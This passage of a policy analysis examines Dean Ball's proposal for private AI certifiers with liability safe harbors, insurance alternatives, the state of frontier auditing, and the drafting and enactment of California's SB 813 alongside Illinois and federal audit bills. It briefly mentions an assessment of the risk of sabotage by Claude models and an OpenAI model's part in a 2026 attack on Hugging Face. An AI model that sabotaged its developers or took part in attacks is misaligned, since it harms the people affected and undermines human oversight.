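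One of Ball's readers asked what would stop a "very cavalier" certifier from offering as little oversight as possible. Ball pointed to the officials who license certifiers and to the rule that revoking a certifier's license ends the liability protection of all its clients. He said revocation would have such serious consequences for a state that only quite bad harm would justify it, and he thought this would make certifiers especially careful about major harms. But a commission might hesitate to revoke a license if doing so would expose several leading companies to lawsuits at once, and certifiers might count on that hesitation.

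The collective penalty deters developers from choosing a lax certifier only if that certifier is likely enough to lose its license. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a lax certifier would save a developer $20 million a year through cheaper audits and faster releases. If the certifier loses its license, the developer will spend several months without protection, and it expects misuse during that gap to cost it $100 million in claims and legal fees. Assuming for simplicity that a strict certifier never loses its license, the lax one is the better deal as long as its yearly chance of revocation is below 20% ($20 million divided by $100 million).

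Now suppose the lax certifier has five clients, and each has an independent 3% chance per year of causing a scandal that ends its license. The chance of at least one such scandal is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. The developer's expected loss is about $14 million, less than the $20 million it saves, so it chooses the lax certifier. With eight clients, the chance rises to about 22% and the expected loss to about $22 million, so the developer would do better with the strict certifier. Because only a handful of companies build frontier models, a certifier may never have that many large clients.

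The calculation changes if revocation also removes protection for past misuse. Suppose the developer would then face $1 billion in claims from earlier years. The lax certifier would be worth choosing only if the chance of revocation were below 2%. The developer's own 3% risk would already be higher than that.

Ball's paper leaves open whether developers can lose their protection retroactively, but in the comments on Hyperdimensional he mentions as "another option" that companies could be retroactively liable for harms egregious enough to make them lose their certification. This suggests that his basic scheme leaves past misuse protected, unless the developer was grossly negligent or worse. The stricter option would apply to the company that caused the harm, while the certifier's other clients would apparently keep their protection for earlier misuse.

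Ball has looked to finance for precedents. One is FINRA, the private body that oversees American securities brokers. It has a near monopoly, so brokers cannot shop around for a more lenient supervisor, but this also means it provides little evidence about how competing certifiers would behave. A closer match is the London Stock Exchange's Alternative Investment Market, which Ball has offered as an example of a working regulatory market. To list its shares there, a company must hire a Nominated Advisor, a private firm that confirms the company meets the admission rules, continues to oversee it and reports breaches to the exchange. These advisors compete for clients, but they cannot attract them by writing weaker admission rules, as Ball's certifiers could. Listed companies also cannot opt out of having an advisor.

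Certifiers might take more care if they had to post capital that they would forfeit for certifying negligently. A certifier that loses its license loses only future income, which may not deter one that wants quick profits. Forfeited capital could also pay victims, for whom Ball's plan provides no fund. But the sum would have to be large to be significant compared with the possible harm, and a large sum would keep out the small new organizations that Ball hopes will experiment.

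Weil would give the certifiers' job to insurers. The government would require frontier developers to carry liability insurance and would set the minimum coverage. An insurer that underestimated a developer's risks would lose its own money. Policies would run for a year and cover the whole company. A major change, such as a new frontier training run, would require a new assessment.

Weil's main historical example is Underwriters Laboratories, which supporters of private certification often cite. Fire insurers backed its creation in 1894 because they paid for fire damage and needed honest tests of electrical equipment. Manufacturers now pay for the tests. Weil thinks this works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might hurt, so they want it to be safe. Much of the risk from frontier AI falls on people who don't buy it, so the customer demand for audits that Brundage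 anticipates may do little to protect them.

Under Weil's plan, victims could still sue, and officials would mainly have to check that insurers were solvent. Under Ball's plan, officials would have the harder job of recognizing when a certifier is too lenient. Weil argues that a government able to do this reliably would have much less reason to outsource the work. That overstates the point a little, because discovering that a certifier ignored breaches is easier than writing and updating the standards.

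Ball told his readers that insurers did not want to enter this market because nobody could model the risks without far more data from real use. One reader pointed out that certifiers would lack the same data. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, supports Ball's doubts about insurance. Insurers cannot see which models their business customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed good ways to verify their customers' security. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, also doubt that liability and insurance can be the main way to regulate AI safety.

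Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had records of losses. He concedes that premiums would not reflect the most extreme catastrophes, because these would bankrupt the insurer too. He wants public oversight for those, and perhaps a rule that makes every frontier developer pay a share when one of them causes a disaster, as American nuclear operators must. Like Ball's revocation rule, this would give each company a stake in the others' conduct, but it would also compensate victims.

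The insurance plan and the safe harbor would be hard to combine. Developers need liability insurance only against claims people can bring, so a full safe harbor would remove much of the risk Weil wants insurers to price.

### Whether anyone can certify frontier safety yet

Even a certifier with perfect incentives would need a reliable way to judge whether a developer's safeguards were adequate. One reader objected in 2025 that no existing safety assessment was good enough to support a certificate. Ball agreed, but said this was less true than a year earlier. He expected the methods to be more mature in another year or so, the earliest his system could begin.

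Brundage had discussed such questions with Ball in a shared online document, where he commented on the March essay and Ball answered some of the comments. In *Dialogue with Dean Ball on his Private Governance Proposal*, Brundage wrote that he found the plan appealing in many ways but that their exchange reached no conclusion. A more hostile commenter, whose remarks someone copied from the same document to Hyperdimensional, predicted that technical standards would be inadequate and considered liability one of the best protections against dangers that no standard anticipates.

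Assessment methods had improved by January 2026, but not enough to resolve the doubts about private certifiers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define an audit as a rigorous outside check of a developer's safety claims and practices, with deep access to non-public information. They write that frontier AI auditing in this sense "does not yet exist". Ball, Weil and Ramakrishnan are co-authors, though authorship did not commit them to every claim.

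The paper proposes four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice, in which assessors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Level 2 requires more access and a broader look at the company, and the paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, and only at Level 4 could an auditor rule out serious deception by the company.

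Some of the paper's findings create problems for Ball's design. He wants certifiers to oversee whole companies, but Brundage and colleagues knew of no explicit outside assessment of a frontier company's safety culture. He proposes yearly audits, but developers change their systems so often that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. The specialized organizations that evaluate frontier AI probably had only a few hundred people doing this work. These assessors also need developers' goodwill to get access to future models, which gives them a reason to soften criticism. The paper lists other ways to pay auditors, such as through insurers or an industry levy, but recommends none because there is too little evidence about which would work.

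This dependence can extend to the tools used in an investigation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated a 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in which an OpenAI model took part. According to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI and worked with a model from the same family as the one involved.

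An earlier METR review shows what an assessor can do with private access. Anthropic asked METR to comment on a pilot report about the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR examined the company's methods, test results and descriptions of its safeguards. It also saw an unredacted version of a related safety document, so it could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits at Level 1.

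Sabotage by a model is a different risk from the misuse that Ball's safe harbor covers, but certifiers would need the same kind of access to judge safeguards against misuse. Even then, a certificate based on a Level 1 audit would depend heavily on what the developer says about itself.

Fathom, which promotes private governance, accepts in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that independent assessment is growing but still falls short of what AI requires. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, is more worried about badly written rules. Its *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, from September 2026, warns that a poor system could protect AI companies more than people. It cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but was apparently too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

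A narrow standard would do more damage under Ball's full safe harbor, because people harmed by something the standard overlooked would also lose their claims against certified developers. His weaker option, the rebuttable presumption, suits the present state of auditing better because victims could still show a court what the certifier had missed.

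## What lawmakers adopted and how Ball's own position moved

In September 2026 California enacted a law on private AI assessors that began as SB 813, a bill much like Ball's proposal. The bill originally offered developers a broader shield from lawsuits than Ball's April paper did, but legislators weakened the shield and then removed it. Over the same period, Ball stopped treating liability protection as something developers must get in return for accepting private oversight.

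### SB 813 as a liability shield

State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced SB 813 in February 2025. Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, was the bill's sponsor, the outside group that promotes a bill in the legislature. In the March essay, Ball wrote, "I have had no role in any political efforts on any legislation." The Foundation for American Innovation's copy of the essay is dated March 20, six days before McNerney amended SB 813 into the version that drew the first detailed criticism.

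That version required California's attorney general to designate one or more "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs), private bodies that would certify AI models and applications. Certification created an affirmative defense to claims for personal injury and property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. To defeat a claim, a defendant had to raise the defense and prove only that the product was certified when the injury happened.

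The defense was broader than the safe harbor in Ball's April paper. A reckless developer could have used it even when the product malfunctioned without being misused. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April 29 hearing, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), concluded that the defense would also protect businesses that deployed a certified product and the people who used it.

The committee gave the example of a company that puts certified driving software into its cars, notices serious safety problems and sends the cars out anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer. In another example, a certified chatbot encourages its users to commit suicide, and a victim's family loses the right to sue that a separate bill, SB 243, would have given them. Both suits could go ahead under Ball's April paper, because its liability protection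 doesn't cover self-driving cars or claims under statutes.

The committee also argued that the defense would reward ignorance, because a business that never looked for dangers in a certified product could not have intended the harm and would keep its protection. Ball makes a similar complaint about negligence law. His proposal has an exception for recklessness, which SB 813 lacked. That exception would help address the committee's objection, because a court might treat deliberate ignorance as reckless.

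The bill gave the attorney general little control over the MROs. The attorney general had to designate at least one MRO, could not change an MRO's plan for certifying products, and would rely on each MRO to audit its own independence from industry. Fathom told the committee that probably only a handful of organizations, including itself, had the expertise to qualify. Fathom was therefore promoting rules for a market it hoped to enter, and a market that small would offer little of the competition Ball wanted.

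Consumer groups and the technology industry both opposed the bill. The Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, argued that a company could already tell a court it had followed good standards, and saw no reason for injured people to lose their claims if an MRO's standards were poor. A coalition that included the Children's Advocacy Institute wanted legislators to drop the shield and simply require oversight. The California Chamber of Commerce thought the attorney general lacked the technical expertise for the job, and complained that the bill left terms such as "heightened care" undefined. TechNet, a technology trade association, preferred established standards bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.

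Ball had described his arrangement as "all upside" for developers, but the bill did not gain the industry's support, even though it offered near-total immunity. Its registered supporters were Fathom and 21 individuals, with no AI company among them. This is only modest evidence against Ball's view, since trade associations speak for many firms besides frontier developers.

McNerney answered the critics by saying that independent experts could adapt standards as the technology changed, without "endless red tape" for developers. A group of scholars made a similar case, calling the bill a "third way" that would remain accountable to government. Content Engine's *Prominent AI Scholars Back Private Governance Model in California* names the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among them. Neither statement explained why a careless developer should not have to pay its victims, and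 McNerney agreed to give up the affirmative defense.

### How the shield disappeared

The replacement was a rebuttable presumption that protected only developers. If a certified product hurt someone, the court would presume the developer had taken reasonable care until it received "admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption". Like the presumption Ball had offered as a weaker option, this would have added little to a developer's existing position. The amended bill also told the attorney general to write conflict-of-interest rules for MROs. The Judiciary Committee approved the amended bill 10 to 0.

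The bill then went to the California Senate Appropriations Committee, which reviews the cost of bills. In *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the committee's analysts warned that the presumption might encourage lawsuits and make trials more complex, with each eight-hour day in court costing about $10,500. They didn't explain why a presumption in favor of defendants would attract plaintiffs. The concern about complexity is easier to understand, because the two sides could argue over what a certificate proved. On May 23, 2025, the committee held the bill, which stopped it for the rest of the year.

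McNerney revived SB 813 in January 2026. The new version replaced the attorney general with a new commission and renamed the private bodies "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). They would still certify products, but the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists no provision that would give certification a benefit in court. TechNet now complained that the framework "lacks clear incentives". Fathom still praised the bill for "legal risk mitigation" and "business incentive alignment", although it no longer contained the provision that best fitted those phrases. The Senate passed the bill 31–7.

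In June McNerney changed the bill so that the seven-member commission would write the standards. It would publish minimum standards for compliance with California law and "advanced safety standards" for products that went well beyond what the law required. IVOs would specialize in applying the advanced standards. This dropped a central part of Ball's design, in which private bodies compete by writing different standards, and moved the bill closer to Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets. One supporter, the Omidyar Network, described the plan in nearly their terms, saying the state would choose the outcomes and independent experts would verify that AI systems achieved them.

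The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, transportation and cybersecurity to set standards for all of them, an argument that resembles Ball's own case against a central regulator. The objection appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 1 analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The analysis also describes an amendment that restored a much weaker provision on lawsuits, under which a court could treat an audit as relevant to a case but not as conclusive.

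Further amendments in August removed the commission. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), the Assembly passed the final version 67–6 on August 30, the Senate agreed 39–0 the same day, and Governor Newsom signed it on September 9. CIO Dive reports that at the same time he signed AB 1405, a companion bill that creates a state registry of AI auditors.

### What the enacted law gives an audited developer

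No safe harbor, affirmative defense or presumption survived in the enacted law. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the text, under which an audit that follows a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. A developer can present the audit as evidence of care but must still defend the case and can lose. Under the law, failing to meet a standard also does not by itself make anyone liable.

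The clause refers to the fact that someone performed an audit. It doesn't mention whether the developer passed or require that an IVO did the work. Plaintiffs might therefore use an audit too, for example to show that a developer ignored a warning. The clause probably changes little, since the Consumer Attorneys said in 2025 that courts could already consider such evidence. It is also close to what Mueller and Yoo recommend.

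The final law does not mention certification of models or developers. The state's Government Operations Agency will designate IVOs that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks, and nobody has to hire one. The agency has until January 1, 2028, to publish application requirements and selection criteria, so California's system may not produce any evidence about private assessors for some time.

The law keeps some of Ball's ideas. Each applicant proposes its own tests and methods, which leaves room for experiment, and the agency will write procedures for suspending IVOs or ending their designation. Developers can still choose and pay their assessor. The law allows fees at market rates but forbids any payment that depends on the result. An assessor could obey that rule and still soften its findings to keep a client. Ball's remedy for lenient certifiers, stripping all their clients of legal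 protection, cannot work here because the clients have no such protection.

### Audits without immunity

A legislature can require audits without offering developers a safe harbor in return, as Illinois legislators did in 2026 with SB 315. The bill covers large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, pay an outside auditor to check each year that they comply with the law, and publish summaries of the auditor's findings. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

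Their support suggests that leading developers will accept outside audits without immunity, at least when their competitors face the same rule. It does not show that they would have volunteered for audits. The Illinois audits also require less of developers than Ball's certifiers might, because the companies write the safety plans themselves.

In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. Under the draft, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that evaluates AI models, would license IVOs. Large frontier developers would have to hire an IVO to audit them twice a year and give it unredacted records. The auditors would check whether a developer had followed its own plan and judge whether its safeguards were adequate.

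Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* points out that the draft did not require companies to act on an auditor's recommendations. An aide to Trahan said the version introduced in Congress would require this. The draft would block state laws on the development of AI models for three years, and several safety groups opposed it. Transformer expected the bill to stall because House Democrats were hostile and Republican leaders were reportedly skeptical.

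| Measure | Status | Audits | What auditors assess | Benefit in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed September 9, 2026 | Voluntary | Risks and internal controls | Audit counts as evidence but does not decide the case |
| Illinois SB 315 | Passed by the legislature; on July 1, 2026, awaiting a signature the governor had signaled he would give | Required every year | Compliance with the law | None in the Assembly committee's summary |
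| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Required twice a year | Compliance and adequacy of safeguards | None in the Assembly committee's summary |

Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also require audits of the largest developers. An August commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that the bill would create a market for independent verification, drawing engineers, security researchers and eventually insurers into organizations outside the AI companies. Ball had hoped that developers' fear of lawsuits would create such a market. A legal requirement would make demand for auditors more certain, but developers' purchases of audits would no longer show whether they find them worth having.

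Several states have made smaller efforts. Virginia passed a law ordering a study, with the report due November 1, 2026. Connecticut chose a pilot program, and legislators in Ohio and Minnesota proposed bills. When TechNet opposed SB 813, it cited the Ohio and Connecticut measures (HB 628 and SB 5) and warned that each state might define best practice differently. Ball had expected private bodies to avoid this problem by working across state lines, but that is harder if each state sets its own standards for them.

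### Ball's return to the common law

Ball worked in the White House for five months of 2025, where he was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed him. After leaving, he drafted a federal statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, that took nearly the opposite approach to liability from his March essay. It declares that the tort tradition is better suited to governing AI than static regulations or licensing.

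The draft preserves state common law, the body of judge-made rules that includes most of tort law. In a case about harm from AI, a court should consider how the developer distributed the model and who had "material control" of the system, meaning both the practical ability and the legal authority to direct it in the situation that caused the harm. This relates to two of Ball's earlier worries, since a company that supplied a model to a careless startup, or released one for anyone to download, could point out that it had no control over what happened next. But under the draft, these factors create no defense or presumption and do not change who has to prove what.

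Ball proposed disclosure requirements in place of certification. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years would have to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Developers of chatbots that had at least 25 million monthly users and that minors were likely to use would have to publish a description of how they want their models to behave. For three years, states could not impose new duties on developers in four areas, including algorithmic discrimination and mental health. The only part of private governance that remains is a requirement that developers explain in their safety plans when they will use outside assessors, including any that state or federal law recognizes.

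In *Be It Enacted*, the essay that introduced the draft, Ball referred to his "change of heart" about the common law. He no longer thought developers urgently needed protection from tort liability. He expected the common law to serve the country well for the next few years and perhaps much longer, though he thought a healthy AI industry might eventually need profound changes to it.

### Auditors return, with a safe harbor as one option

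By February 2026 Ball was again arguing for private oversight. California and New York now had laws requiring large developers to publish safety plans, but no institution checked whether the companies followed them. When OpenAI released its GPT-5.3-Codex model that month, an advocacy group accused it within a day of breaking the California law. Ball (2026), in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, took no side, but he thought the dispute showed the need for a trusted body to settle such questions. He based the idea on financial auditing, in which private firms check a company's accounts against standards that another private body writes under government supervision. He estimated that audit fees average less than 0.1% of a public company's revenue.

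In the essay, Ball suggested that an insurer could agree to cover some of a developer's legal liability if the developer passed verification. This arrangement works only if developers remain liable, since otherwise they would have nothing to insure. It is closer to Weil's plan than to Ball's 2025 proposal, and the essay does not mention a safe harbor. Ball disclosed that he advised an AI insurance startup and held a small stake in it. He was also still affiliated with Fathom.

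Ball made his fullest later statement in June 2026, after the Trump administration had begun restricting the release of the most capable models. He complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to win approval. In *What Should Be Done*, he proposed that government license several private auditors, perhaps one for cyber risks, another for biological risks and a third for companies' use of AI to build better AI. He wanted to regulate companies rather than individual models, as he had in his 2025 proposal and in a paper written with Ramakrishnan.

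The auditors would start by checking whether companies followed their own safety plans. Ball conceded that it was legitimate to criticize this, but he thought the leading developers were currently best placed to write good plans. Auditors would learn from their access to the companies, and shared standards might emerge within a few years. He was neutral about whether private bodies or a government agency should eventually write those standards, whereas in 2025 he had wanted private bodies to write them from the start.

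Ball had also stopped tying certification so closely to immunity. He wrote that government could require certification, buy models only from certified companies, or offer a "carrot" by which a certified company "could enjoy a safe harbor in liability contexts". He did not say which claims the safe harbor would cover. He expected certification to matter even without these measures, because large corporations would avoid uncertified developers and insurers might refuse to cover them. He also welcomed the Great American AI Act as "very close" to what he wanted, although it made audits compulsory.

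Ball wrote this essay shortly before starting a job at OpenAI, one of the companies the auditors would examine. He had announced on June 18, in *That Untravell'd World* (Ball, 2026), that he would join on July 6 to lead a new team on frontier AI policy while remaining a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation. He asked readers to treat the June proposal as his own, not OpenAI's. OpenAI had an interest in how strict the auditors would be and whether certification brought legal protection, but it had endorsed the Illinois audit requirement before he arrived.
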